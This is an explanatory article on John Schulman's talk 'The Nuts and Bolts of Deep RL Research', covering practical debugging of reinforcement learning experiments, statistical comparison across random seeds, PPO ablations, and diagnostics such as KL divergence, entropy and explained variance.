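# John Schulman's "Nuts and Bolts of Deep RL Research" as advice on debugging experiments

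## What was the talk, and why did deep reinforcement learning need debugging advice?

"The Nuts and Bolts of Deep RL Research" is a talk that John Schulman, a machine learning researcher then at OpenAI, gave in December 2016 and August 2017. It collects practical advice on getting deep reinforcement learning experiments to work and finding out what is wrong when they don't. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error. The program takes actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. RL is "deep" when the program is a neural network. By 2016 researchers had used the method to play Atari games and Go and to make simulated robots walk, but anyone who wrote such a program from scratch could still expect to spend weeks getting it to work.

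### The training loop

William Falcon's *DeepRLHacks* (2017) is a page of notes he took the second time Schulman gave the talk. According to Falcon, Schulman suggested testing a new algorithm on a simulated pendulum, which also makes it easy to see how the training works.

A rod hangs from a pivot, and a motor at the pivot can twist it to either side. The aim is to swing the rod upright and keep it there. The motor is too weak to lift the rod in one go, so the program has to rock it back and forth first. In the version that the Farama Foundation maintains, the program observes the angle (as a cosine and a sine) and the speed of rotation, and at every time step it receives the reward

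r = −(θ² + 0.1 θ̇² + 0.001 u²)

where θ is the angle from upright in radians, θ̇ the speed and u the torque, or twisting force. The best possible reward is 0, for a rod that stands still and upright with the motor off. A rod that hangs motionless earns −π², about −9.87, and the worst possible reward is about −16.27. An episode lasts 200 steps.

The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network that outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, from which the program draws a torque at random. Drawing at random lets the program try different torques, which is the only way it discovers better ones. The simulator, which RL researchers call the environment, applies the torque, moves the rod and returns the next observation and reward.

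What the program tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by 0.37. A rod that hangs motionless for a whole episode has a return of about −1,974 without discounting and about −855 at γ = 0.99.

The case for discounting here is mostly statistical. In his May 2016 lecture slides, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schulman (2016) pointed out that the return after an action mixes that action's effect with the effects of all later actions. Only the first action's effect is signal and the rest is noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls roughly as one over the length of the episode. Discounting removes some of the noise but introduces bias, because the program also neglects real long-term consequences.

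A second learned component, the value function, predicts the return from each situation. Suppose it predicts −600 for the rod's current position, and the episode then brings −480. The torques did better than expected by 120, and a policy gradient update makes them more likely. Had the episode brought −720, the same update would have made them less likely. In symbols, the update moves the network's parameters in the direction

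∇ log π(a | s) × (G − V(s))

averaged over all the steps collected, where π(a | s) is the probability (for a continuous torque, the probability density) that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and V(s) is the value function's prediction. The subtraction looks like a detail. But every reward in the pendulum task is zero or negative, so without it nearly every update would push down the probability of whatever the program had just tried, good or bad. The average over very many samples would still point the right way. With the number of samples that anyone can afford, it would be far noisier.

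After the update the program collects new episodes with the changed policy, refits the value function and starts again.

### Why broken code looks like slow learning

In most software, a serious mistake causes a crash or an obviously wrong answer. Achiam (2018) wrote in *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, OpenAI's guide for newcomers, that broken RL code "almost always fails silently". The program runs, but the agent never learns the task. Achiam lists the usual causes as a wrong equation, a calculation on the wrong distribution, and data that goes to the wrong place. None of these errors stops the program, so the network keeps adjusting to whatever numbers it receives.

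Worse, a bug can be harmless on one task and prevent learning on another. For example, an indexing bug in the pendulum task might credit each torque only with rewards from the next step onward, dropping the current step's reward. The simulator computes each reward from the angle and speed before the torque moves the rod, so the torque affects the dropped reward only through the term 0.001u², which is 0.004 at the maximum torque of 2. The rod still swings up, and the learning curve looks normal. On a task that gives its only reward at the moment of the right action and then ends, the same bug would discard that reward and leave the program with nothing to learn from. Achiam warns that code with a breaking bug will sometimes work in one environment, and advises testing in more than one.

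An RL agent also produces its own training data, so a bad update affects the data it learns from next, whereas an image classifier trains on a fixed set of labelled pictures. If an error in the value function makes the update favour the wrong torques, the next batch of episodes comes from a worse policy, and the value function is then fitted to that batch. By the time the researcher looks at the curves, every part of the system seems to be at fault. In the May slides, Schulman had listed the shifting statistics of observations and rewards among the difficulties of policy gradient methods. Ilya Kuzovkin's *Notes on NIPS 2016*, from the conference where Schulman first gave the talk, record the same point from a tutorial there, with the remark that too big a step in a wrong direction "might break everything".

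A training run can fail even without a bug. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a run in which a simulated two-part arm was supposed to reach for a target. The random initial weights happened to produce extreme forces, so the arm began to spin at full speed, and from then on nearly all the data showed a spinning arm. To find anything better, the program would have had to take several braking actions in a row by chance, and in that run it never did.

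Irpan, who worked at Google Brain, also gives an example of how chance can make failures hard to diagnose. Irpan was reimplementing a published algorithm related to Q-learning, a family of methods that learn how good each action is and pick the best. Irpan expected this to take two to three weeks, and the paper's first author was in the same building to answer questions, but it took six weeks because of several software bugs. After fixing them all, Irpan ran the program ten times on the pendulum, changing only the random seed (the number that determines a run's random choices), and three of the runs still failed.

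Irpan's code was correct, and the task was about the easiest in continuous control. If a classifier did no better than chance in three runs out of ten, its programmer would be sure there was a bug. In RL, a single failed run could mean a bug, bad settings or bad luck, and even Irpan's correct code would fail three times in a row about once in 37 attempts. This was one researcher's experience with one algorithm, but it wasn't unusual. Irpan quotes a comment by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, who had needed about six weeks to get a policy gradient program to work half the time on a range of problems.

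Comparing a program with someone else's is of limited help in debugging. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson and colleagues, 2018) found that different implementations of the same algorithm perform differently on the same task, even with the same settings. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024), a long methods paper, still opened by calling the design of RL experiments "no small task".

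### The two occasions and what survives of them

Schulman first gave the talk on 9 December 2016 in Barcelona, at the Deep Reinforcement Learning workshop of NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The workshop book, issued two days earlier (NIPS, 2016), lists Schulman as speaking at 10:00, and the NIPS website lists him as an invited speaker, but neither gives a title. The title "The Nuts and Bolts of Deep Reinforcement Learning Research" appears under Schulman's name at that workshop in *NIPS 2016*, a list of the conference's talks that the GitHub user hindupuravinash (2016) began two days after the workshop. The entry linked to a file of slides. Kuzovkin's notes give nearly the same title and include a paragraph on the content.

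The second occasion was the Deep RL Bootcamp in Berkeley on 26 and 27 August 2017, a two-day course for more than 150 participants. The official page, *Deep RL Bootcamp* (2017), lists the talk as Core Lecture 6 under a slightly different title, "Nuts and Bolts of Deep RL Experimentation". Falcon and Hido, who both attended, wrote down the old title. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Bootcamp*, a report for one of the sponsors, Hido wrote that the practical tips may have been a highlight of the event, because research papers mention such things only in passing. Falcon put the notes on GitHub on 28 August. The organisers later released a video of the lecture, which is available on the official page with the slides.

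Schulman was by then known for two policy gradient algorithms. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO, 2015) limits how far a single update can move the policy, and proximal policy optimization (PPO, 2017) is its simpler successor. The names of both OpenAI and UC Berkeley appear on the slides of *Deep Reinforcement Learning through Policy Optimization*, a 2016 tutorial by Abbeel and Schulman. Schulman left OpenAI in 2024 and joined the start-up Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

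### The advice in order

Falcon's notes are organized by the stages of a project. They start with new algorithms, which Schulman advises testing on small problems with a known answer and on a few environments that the researcher knows well. Next, when the task is new, he advises making it easier until the program shows "signs of life", then making it harder again step by step. A researcher who trains from camera images might start by giving the program the position of the relevant object directly. If a robot is rewarded only when it hits its target, the researcher might temporarily reward it for getting closer instead.

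When it is unclear what the observations and rewards should be, or whether RL suits the problem at all, Schulman recommended watching a policy that acts at random. If it sometimes does the right thing, a policy gradient method can make that behaviour more frequent, but if it never does, training will probably fail too. Researchers can also try to control the system themselves using exactly the observations the agent gets, since preprocessing can remove a crucial detail. Schulman also advised running several established methods as baselines on any new problem. One of them, the cross-entropy method, is very simple but "works embarrassingly well", according to the May slides. It draws many random settings of the policy's parameters, keeps roughly the best-scoring fifth, draws new ones around those, and repeats.

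Schulman advises researchers reproducing published results to use more data than seems necessary, and larger batches, because noise swamps the signal in a small batch. He had trouble with TRPO himself until he increased the batch size to 100,000 time steps. He also recommends getting the program to work a little before tuning it towards the published score. Achiam is stricter, advising newcomers to assume there is a bug and search hard for it before they change the settings.

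The notes then list habits for continuing development once something works: varying every setting to see how sensitive the method is, rerunning old benchmark tasks regularly, repeating runs with different seeds, automating the experiments, and removing tricks that duplicate one another.

In the part on tuning, Schulman advised rescaling observations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using all the data since the start of training, because a scale based on recent data keeps changing the problem the optimiser is solving. His rule for rewards was to scale them but never shift them, since a shift affects the agent's "will to live". On the pendulum a shift would do no damage in principle, because every episode lasts 200 steps and adding 10 to each reward adds the same amount to every episode. But a shift can change the best behaviour for a walking robot whose episode ends when it falls. If the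 robot loses 1 point per step, it does best to fall over at once, but if a shift turns that loss into a gain of 1 point, it does best to stay up as long as possible. Irpan repeats a similar story from a colleague, which Irpan describes as second-hand, about an agent that learned to walk out of bounds because ending the episode at 0 was better than staying in and collecting penalties.

The rest of the tuning advice is to convert the discount factor into seconds of real time, check that a human could control the system at the chosen frame rate, and look at the best and worst episode returns as well as the average. Episode length can improve before the reward does, for example when an agent still loses every game but takes longer to lose.

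The notes finish with advice for particular families of algorithm. For policy gradients, they recommend monitoring the entropy of the policy, the KL divergence between successive policies and the explained variance of the value function. They also recommend initializing the policy's last layer at or near zero, which guards against the kind of start that left Irpan's arm spinning. The advice for Q-learning is shorter, and consists of watching how much memory the stored experience uses, experimenting with the learning rate schedule and being patient.

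Kuzovkin's paragraph on the 2016 version covers many of the same topics as Falcon's notes, including signs of life, random agents, human control, sensitivity to settings and multiple seeds. Two listeners reported these points from talks eight months apart, which is decent evidence that they were Schulman's. The policy gradient diagnostics appear in Falcon's notes but not in Kuzovkin's paragraph. They may have been new in 2017, or Kuzovkin may have left them out of a very short summary.

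Neither set of notes contains a controlled test of the advice, such as a comparison of projects that followed it with projects that did not, and Falcon gives numbers without sample sizes or ranges. The advice is based on the experience of one very good practitioner, largely with simulated robots and Atari games. Achiam recommends many of the same habits, but this adds limited support because Achiam was writing for Schulman's employer and lists the talk among the references. Falcon's shorthand also needs careful reading. For example, Falcon writes that with a discount factor of 0.99 "you're ignoring what happened 100 steps ago", but rewards at that distance still carry more than a third of their weight.

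## How do you test a new method, and tell a real gain from noise?

Schulman first tests a new algorithm on the pendulum, whose state has only two quantities, angle and speed. A researcher can therefore draw the value function's predictions for every combination of the two as a coloured map. According to *DeepRLHacks*, Schulman suggested checking whether the map is smooth enough and how it changes during training.

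The pendulum task also allows some stricter checks. No reward is positive, so a predicted return well above zero is an error in any state. The highest values should lie around the upright position at low speed. Left and right are equivalent, so once training has settled, a rod leaning 30° to one side should have about the same value as its mirror image. The learning curve alone could hide all of these errors.

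The next step is to test the method on a problem designed so that it should succeed. Schulman's example was hierarchical RL, in which the program learns to divide a task into subtasks. Tests of such a method should start with a task that has an obvious hierarchy, such as fetching a key and then opening a door. If the method finds no structure there, it is unlikely to find any in a harder task.

Schulman also warned against fitting the method to its toy problem. Someone who keeps adjusting a hierarchical method on a task with a key and a door may end up with a method that works only on tasks of that kind. He recommended keeping a set of benchmarks and rerunning it from time to time, because a change that helps on one problem can hurt on others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* shows that which algorithm does better can also depend on the task. On a simulated running robot called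 HalfCheetah, DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, reached an average return of 5,037 against 1,255 for TRPO. On Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot, DDPG got 31 and TRPO 214. The 95% intervals were far apart on both tasks, so a researcher who tested only one would have drawn a confident but wrong conclusion about the other.

Schulman knew the hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, well enough to tell how fast it should learn and to spot odd behaviour. Returns alone can mislead someone without this familiarity. A Swimmer that curls up and flails gets a return of about 130, so its learning curve suggests progress even though it never learns to swim. PyTorch's documentation page *Things to consider when debugging RL* still recommends using toy problems with known best returns and watching the agent.

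### Probe environments

Andy Jones, in a blog post on debugging RL, objects that simple environments show that something is wrong but not where. If the rod never swings up, the fault could be in the value function, the discounting, the policy update or the settings. Jones therefore uses "probe environments", tasks so trivial that each one exercises only a little more of the program than the last. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, from the documentation of an RL software library, recommends Jones's post and supplies the probes ready-made. The first four work as follows:

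1. The agent sees one fixed observation, has one action, receives a reward of 1, and the episode ends. The value function should learn to predict 1. The policy has nothing to choose, so a failure points to the value function's loss or its optimiser.
2. The observation now varies at random between two values, and the reward is +1 for one and −1 for the other. A program that passes the first probe and fails here can learn a constant but isn't using its input properly.
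3. The episode lasts two steps, with different observations and a reward of 1 only at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, the predictions should be 0.99 and then 1. If both are 1, the program isn't discounting, and if the first is 0, the later reward isn't reaching the earlier step.
4. There is one observation again but two actions, which earn +1 and −1. This is the first probe in which the policy matters. If the earlier ones worked, the likely culprits are the comparison of return with prediction, the policy's loss and its update.

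A fifth probe makes the right action depend on the observation, so the policy and the value function have to work together.

The first probe would catch the indexing bug from the previous section, which dropped the current step's reward but still let the pendulum swing up. The current step's reward is the only one in that probe, so the value function would learn 0 instead of 1. The probes can't replace the pendulum, though, because a program can pass all five and still explore too little or fail in episodes of several hundred steps.

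AgileRL has extended the idea to language models. In the simplest version, the model sees a fixed prompt and earns +1 if its answer contains a particular digit, and −1 otherwise. A model that printed every digit would always earn +1. Some of AgileRL's scripts guard against this by measuring success with an exact match instead of the reward.

### Making a new task learnable

Simplifying the reward on a new task, as Schulman advises, can teach the agent the wrong behavior. Suppose a robot arm should touch a target, and the episode ends when it does. If the researcher replaces the single reward for touching with a positive reward at every step for being close, the arm earns the most reward by hovering beside the target without touching it. A penalty at each step proportional to the distance avoids this, because touching the target ends the penalties.

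Simple arithmetic explains Schulman's test with a random policy. If random actions succeed in one episode out of 1,000 and each batch holds 50 episodes, about 95% of batches contain no success. When success is the only reward, those batches give the policy almost nothing to learn from. A batch of 5,000 episodes would contain about five successes, which is one reason larger batches can help a stalled program start learning.

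How long the agent holds each action also affects how far it explores. An agent that moves one unit left or right at random ends up about 10 units from its start after 100 frames. If it draws a new action only every fourth frame, it gets about 20 units away. Schulman advised choosing the time step with this in mind.

Trying to control the system by hand can also reveal what information is missing from the observations. A single frame of the video game Pong, for example, doesn't show which way the ball is moving. *DeepRLHacks* credits Karpathy with the remedy of giving the program the difference between two frames.

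### Why rewards can be scaled but not shifted

The shift that would keep the walking robot on its feet can ruin a task the agent is supposed to finish. Suppose an agent has to leave a maze, loses 1 point per step and has at most 200 steps. The shortest route takes 10 steps and has a return of −10, while wandering until time runs out has a return of −200. Multiplying every reward by 0.1 changes these returns to −1 and −20, so leaving is still better. Adding 2 to every reward turns each −1 into +1, which changes the returns to 10 for the shortest route and 200 for wandering. An agent that maximises its return will then avoid the exit.

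Without discounting, multiplying the rewards by a positive number k multiplies every return by k, which preserves their order. Adding c to each reward adds cT to the return of an episode with T steps. If the agent's actions affect T, adding c gives the agent an incentive to make episodes longer (or shorter, if c is negative).

Schulman recommends standardising observations in the usual way, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. But he warns against shifting rewards, which subtracting their mean would do. In the maze, every reward is −1, so subtracting the mean would make every reward 0 and give the agent no reason to leave. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI's PPO code divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards, without subtracting the mean.

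Jones disagrees with automatic scaling even in this form and prefers to multiply rewards by a hand-picked constant. An automatic scale keeps changing what the value function has to predict, and it adds another place for bugs. But returns on the hopper grow from almost nothing to nearly 3,000 during training, and no single constant suits both ends of that range. Henderson and colleagues tried different constants with DDPG and found large but inconsistent effects. In one HalfCheetah example, learning failed when the constant was below 0.01. A hand-picked constant is easier to reason about while debugging, but it has to be checked again on every new task.

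### Baselines and batch size

Schulman's baselines for a new problem were the cross-entropy method, a policy gradient method, and some kind of Q-learning. Engstrom and colleagues cite two studies in which fairly simple random search matched PPO and TRPO on many benchmark tasks, so simple baselines are worth running.

A baseline's score depends on its code and settings. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings, and after two million steps the average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205. For PPO on the same task, a policy network with two layers of 64 units reached 2,201, while one with layers of 400 and 300 units ended at −1,180. A mediocre new method could therefore beat TRPO or PPO on this task if the baseline used a weak implementation or an unsuitable network. Henderson and colleagues recommend first tuning a baseline until it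 at least matches its originally published performance.

The advice to use larger batches needs some care in comparisons. Engstrom and colleagues used 2,048 steps per update. Schulman's 100,000 steps are about 49 times as many, which would reduce the noise in each update about sevenfold if the steps were independent. Steps from the same episode aren't independent, so the reduction is smaller. Larger batches also mean fewer updates, and two million steps would allow only 20 instead of 977. A very large batch is therefore useful for finding out whether a program can learn at all, but it often won't reach the best score possible in a fixed number of steps.

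### One algorithm that looks like three

Schulman showed a chart of a single algorithm run on seven tasks with different random seeds, presented as if it compared three algorithms. One of the three seemed to do best throughout.

It is easy to calculate how often chance produces a pattern like this. If three identical methods are equally likely to win each task, and ties don't occur, the probability that a particular one wins at least four of the seven is

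(35 × 8 + 21 × 4 + 7 × 2 + 1) / 3⁷ = 379/2187 ≈ 17%

Two methods can't both win four out of seven, so the probability of an apparent overall winner is three times as high, about 52%. The probability that some method wins all seven tasks is much lower, at 1 in 729. Falcon writes that one algorithm looked as if it "might be doing best on all problems", so either the lead was less complete than that or Schulman had picked a striking example.

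Running more seeds wouldn't change the 52%. If each method's score were an average over 100 runs, one of the three identical methods would still come first on each task, though by a smaller margin. Counting wins is therefore a poor way to compare methods, and researchers have to compare each gap in score with the spread between runs.

Henderson and colleagues made a similar demonstration in 2017 with real learning curves. They ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test comparing them, averaged over the whole of training, gave p = 0.0016. However, the paper shows only one of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer give another example in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), where a comparison of two sets of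 five seeds from the same algorithm gave p = 0.031.

A sound test at the 5% level should find a false difference between identical methods in about one of every 20 comparisons, whether it uses five seeds or fifty. When *GEP-PG* (2018) repeatedly compared groups of 20 identical DDPG runs on Continuous Mountain Car, its tests found a difference at most 5.1% of the time. The chance of at least one false difference grows with the number of comparisons, reaching about 30% for seven independent tests, one for each task in a chart like Schulman's. Colas and colleagues suggest dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which would require p below about 0.007 here.

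### How many seeds are enough?

The main benefit of more seeds is that smaller real gains become detectable. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a gain that exists, the standard approximation for the number of runs per method is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in seed, and Δ is the gain. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models with RL, gives the same figures for a σ of 5 percentage points: 16 seeds for a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. It adds that almost nobody runs a hundred seeds.

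Three seeds are rarely enough for simulated control tasks. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe RL, ran its methods with 20 seeds on eight environments. With only three seeds, the confidence bands overlapped for most of training and the ranking of the methods was unclear. The average width of the uncertainty interval fell from about 90% at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

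Researchers can use fewer runs if they start both methods from the same situations and compare the runs in pairs. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate random seeds for the agent and the environment, which keeps the starting situations the same. With one global seed, initializing a larger network uses more random numbers, so the environment starts differently for the two methods even when both have "seed 0". If paired results have a correlation of 0.5, the comparison needs half as many runs as an unpaired one. The correlation may be much lower in long training runs, because the agents soon act differently and collect different data.

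### What ablations revealed about PPO

Even a real gain may not come from a paper's main idea. Schulman advised removing duplicate tricks because most of them normalise something or improve the optimisation. Engstrom and colleagues later tested the tricks in two of Schulman's algorithms, TRPO and PPO. PPO's claimed improvement over TRPO was clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio in one update. But the standard PPO code also contained nine details that the TRPO code lacked, such as scaling rewards and normalising observations. Engstrom and colleagues trained both algorithms with and without such details, using at least 80 agents for each average return.

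| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with PPO's code details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the code details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

Replacing TRPO's update with PPO's, without PPO's implementation details, changed the return by −56, +99 and +88 on the three simulated robots. Adding those details to TRPO raised the return by 259, 423 and 444. TRPO with the details beat PPO on Humanoid. So most of PPO's lead on these tasks came from details that its paper barely described or left out.

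The evidence against clipping itself is weaker. Engstrom and colleagues also trained PPO without clipping and saw little difference. The 95% intervals with and without clipping overlap on two of the three robots, but on Walker2d the return fell from 3,292 to 2,867 without clipping, and the intervals don't overlap.

A further experiment tested all 16 combinations of four details, with five seeds and a separately tuned learning rate for each. Testing combinations is important because two tricks that do the same job can each look useless when removed one at a time. Reward scaling, network initialisation and a falling learning rate were all necessary for the best results, but the fourth detail, a limit on changes to the value function, was not. Schulman was right that some tricks are unnecessary, but it took a large experiment to find out which. Although the team was careful, its first implementation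 of both algorithms had a bug, which a colleague found.

### Seeds and language models

Language models add another source of noise, because the same trained model can answer the same question differently each time. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each without retraining. Accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points with the random seed on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems worth 3.3 points each. They recommend at least ten evaluation runs on sets this small.

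They then retested published models that other groups had made by applying RL to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The original model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 over ten runs. Three versions from the Open-RS project, which had reported gains of 10 to 15% on mathematics benchmarks, scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. The largest of these gains, 2.6 points, is smaller than its standard error of about 2.9. Another version, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0%, more than three standard errors above the original, and also improved on the following year's problems. It was the only version with robust gains across benchmarks. By contrast, Hochlehnert and colleagues consistently found significant gains when RL started from models without such reasoning training.

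These repeats measure only the noise in testing one finished model. They don't measure how much the results would change with a second training run or a different sample of test questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, calls the sampling of questions the dominant source of uncertainty in benchmark scores.

Estimates of the noise between training runs vary widely. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which used supervised fine-tuning without RL, three runs of the same recipe on a 35-billion-parameter model differed by more than the gain from any change to the data or recipe. *SD-Search* (2026), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model with RL to answer questions using a search engine, found a standard deviation of 0.8 points over five seeds. Its method beat one rival by 2.4 points, with a higher score on every seed, and tied with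 another. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used RL to train models to write code, the standard deviation was at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model.

If σ is 0.5 points, a handful of runs per method is enough to detect a two-point gain, compared with 99 if σ is 5 points, as in *What Broke & Why*. But the 0.5 is estimated from only three runs. Assuming a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true σ is roughly 0.3 to 3 points. At 3 points, detecting the same gain would take 36 runs per method.

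## What do KL divergence, entropy and value-function fit reveal about a run?

Repeated runs can show whether a gain is real, but not why a run fails. To diagnose failures, Schulman recommended watching three quantities inside the training loop: how far each update moves the policy, how random the policy's actions are, and how well the value function predicts returns. All three are still standard, and the documentation for RLinf, a current RL framework, lists them on its *Training Metrics* page. Falcon's notes cover each in a few short points, without formulas.

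### How far an update moves the policy

The KL divergence between the policy before an update, p, and the policy after it, q, is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log (p(a) / q(a))

summed over the actions in one situation and then averaged over the situations in the batch. It is zero if nothing has changed. *DeepRLHacks* gives two reference points from the talk: 0.01 is very small and 10 is too much. For a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability, 0.01 is a change from 50/50 to about 57/43. To reach 10, the probability of one action would have to fall from a half to about one in two billion.

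The pendulum's policy draws its torque from a bell curve. If an update shifts the mean of the curve by d and leaves its standard deviation σ alone, then

KL = d² / (2σ²)

A KL of 0.01 is therefore a shift of 0.14 standard deviations, and the old and new curves share 94% of their area. A KL of 10 is a shift of 4.5 standard deviations, and the curves share 2.5% of their area. With σ = 1, that shift is larger than the width of the motor's whole range, from −2 to 2.

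A step that large also spoils the data that follow. The program computes each update from actions the old policy tried. If the new policy almost never takes those actions, the batch contains almost no evidence about what will happen under the new policy. The new policy then leads the rod into situations the value function wasn't trained on, and the function's wrong predictions distort the next update.

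The theory behind TRPO is far stricter than Schulman's rule of thumb. As Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, set it out, the new policy's true return is at least

L − (4βγ / (1 − γ)²) × KL_max

where L is the estimate from the old data, β is the largest advantage (the gap between an action's expected return and the average for that situation) and KL_max is the largest KL in any situation. At γ = 0.99 the factor in front of KL_max is 39,600β. Even with β = 1, a KL of 0.01 lowers the guaranteed return by 396. Working programs take steps much larger than any the theory covers, so the 0.01 is a figure from experience.

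Large steps don't always do harm. On Hopper, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that standard PPO, which goes over each batch ten times, kept exceeding its own limit on how much an action's probability may change. PPO with a single pass stayed within the limit but did worse. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, however, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots and concluded that limits on policy change are crucial for learning from few samples. Data reuse may explain the difference. Andrychowicz and colleagues think plain policy gradients did badly in their tests because the program reused data that no longer matched the policy. The plain method that Wang and colleagues tested hardly has this problem, because it updates the policy only once per batch. KL is probably most worth watching in programs that make many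 updates from the same data.

A small average KL can include a large change in a few situations. For example, a KL of 1 in 1% of situations and 0 in the rest averages 0.01. The same change in the network's outputs also produces a larger KL when the policy is less random. A shift of 0.14 in the mean torque gives a KL of 0.01 at σ = 1 but 1 at σ = 0.1.

KL measures only the size of a policy update, so an update with an ordinary KL can still point the wrong way. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) compared the gradients that PPO and TRPO typically compute from about 2,000 environment steps with a much better estimate from ten million. The correlation was poor, and sometimes zero or negative, even in runs where the return kept improving.

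### Whether the policy still explores

Entropy measures how random the choice of action is. For a policy that picks from a list of actions, it is

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Four equally likely actions give ln 4, or about 1.39. If one action has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. For a bell curve the formula is

H = ½ log(2πeσ²) ≈ 1.42 + log σ

which gives 1.42 at σ = 1, 0.73 at σ = 0.5 and −0.88 at σ = 0.1. A negative value is normal for continuous actions. The trend is what counts, and each halving of σ lowers the entropy by 0.69.

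The sign of an entropy metric is worth checking before reading its curve. The *Logger* page for Stable-Baselines3, a widely used RL library, defines "entropy_loss" as the negative of the average entropy, so the curve goes up as the policy becomes less random. RLinf's page describes its own "entropy_loss" simply as the policy entropy.

If entropy falls too fast, the policy stops trying alternatives, and a policy gradient can reinforce only the actions the policy takes. In a batch of 2,048 steps, an action with a probability of 1% comes up about 20 times, but at 0.01% it appears in only about one batch in five. A policy that has settled on the wrong action by then may keep choosing it for the rest of the run.

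If entropy doesn't fall at all, the policy is still acting more or less at random. The learning rate may be too low, the returns may be too noisy, or a bug may be keeping the gradient from reaching the policy. Occasionally nothing is wrong, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the safest policy is always to play at random.

Schulman's remedies for a fast fall in entropy were a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. The penalty subtracts a multiple of the KL from the objective, which slows every change to the policy. The bonus adds βH, where H is the entropy and β is a weight the researcher chooses, and this changes which policy is best. In a task with one decision and two actions that earn 1 and 0, the best policy picks the better action 99.995% of the time with β = 0.1, but only 73% of the time with β = 1, however long training lasts. An oversized bonus is therefore another reason entropy may not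 fall. Shrinking the rewards tenfold has the same effect as raising β tenfold, so a change in reward scaling can cause this problem by accident.

In their large study, Andrychowicz and colleagues tested entropy bonuses, KL penalties and several related regularizers, and found that they helped significantly only on HalfCheetah. They suggest that PPO's clipping already has the same effect as the KL terms, and that a careful choice of initial policy makes the entropy bonus unnecessary. Their tasks all give frequent rewards, so the results could differ where rewards are hard to find.

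The more serious limitation, which Schulman raised himself, is that random actions don't guarantee that the agent sees many situations. An agent that steps left or right with equal probability has the highest entropy possible, yet it would reach a door 50 steps to its right within 100 steps only about once in 2.7 million episodes. Schulman said he cared more about entropy over states but had no good way to calculate it. For the pendulum, a plot of the angles and speeds visited so far shows how much the agent has explored, but a robot with dozens of joint positions and speeds has too many dimensions to plot this way.

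### The policy before training

Schulman advised making the policy's last layer zero or tiny to maximise entropy at the start. This works as described when the policy chooses from a list of actions. If the network's raw outputs for four actions are 2, 0, 0 and 0, the first action starts with a probability of 71%. Making the last layer's weights 100 times smaller reduces the 2 to 0.02 and the probability to 25.4%, close to an even 25%. *Entropy-Aware Model Initialization for Effective Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) supports the reasoning. It reports that training often fails when the initial entropy is low, and that the initial entropy varies widely with the random weights. It proposes redrawing the weights until the entropy passes a threshold.

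With continuous actions, the last layer sets the mean of the bell curve, so shrinking its weights moves the mean close to zero in every situation. The entropy depends on σ, which many programs store separately, and in those programs shrinking the last layer leaves the entropy unchanged. Andrychowicz and colleagues confirmed the advice to shrink the last layer: making its weights 100 times smaller improved performance on Humanoid by 66%. But they also found that a fairly low initial σ of 0.5 worked best on four of the five robots, which contradicts the idea of maximising randomness. The robots accept actions between −1 and 1, and about 32% of draws fall outside that range at σ = 1, compared with 5% at σ = 0.5. A very random policy therefore often pushes the motors to their limits.

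### Whether the value function predicts anything

Explained variance compares the value function's errors with the variation in the returns:

EV = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

Suppose four situations have returns of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Predictions of 3, 4, 6 and 7 give an explained variance of 0.9. Predicting the same number everywhere gives 0, and predicting the returns in reverse order (8, 6, 4 and 2) gives −3. According to Falcon, a negative value may mean that the value function is overfitting or noisy, and the settings probably need tuning.

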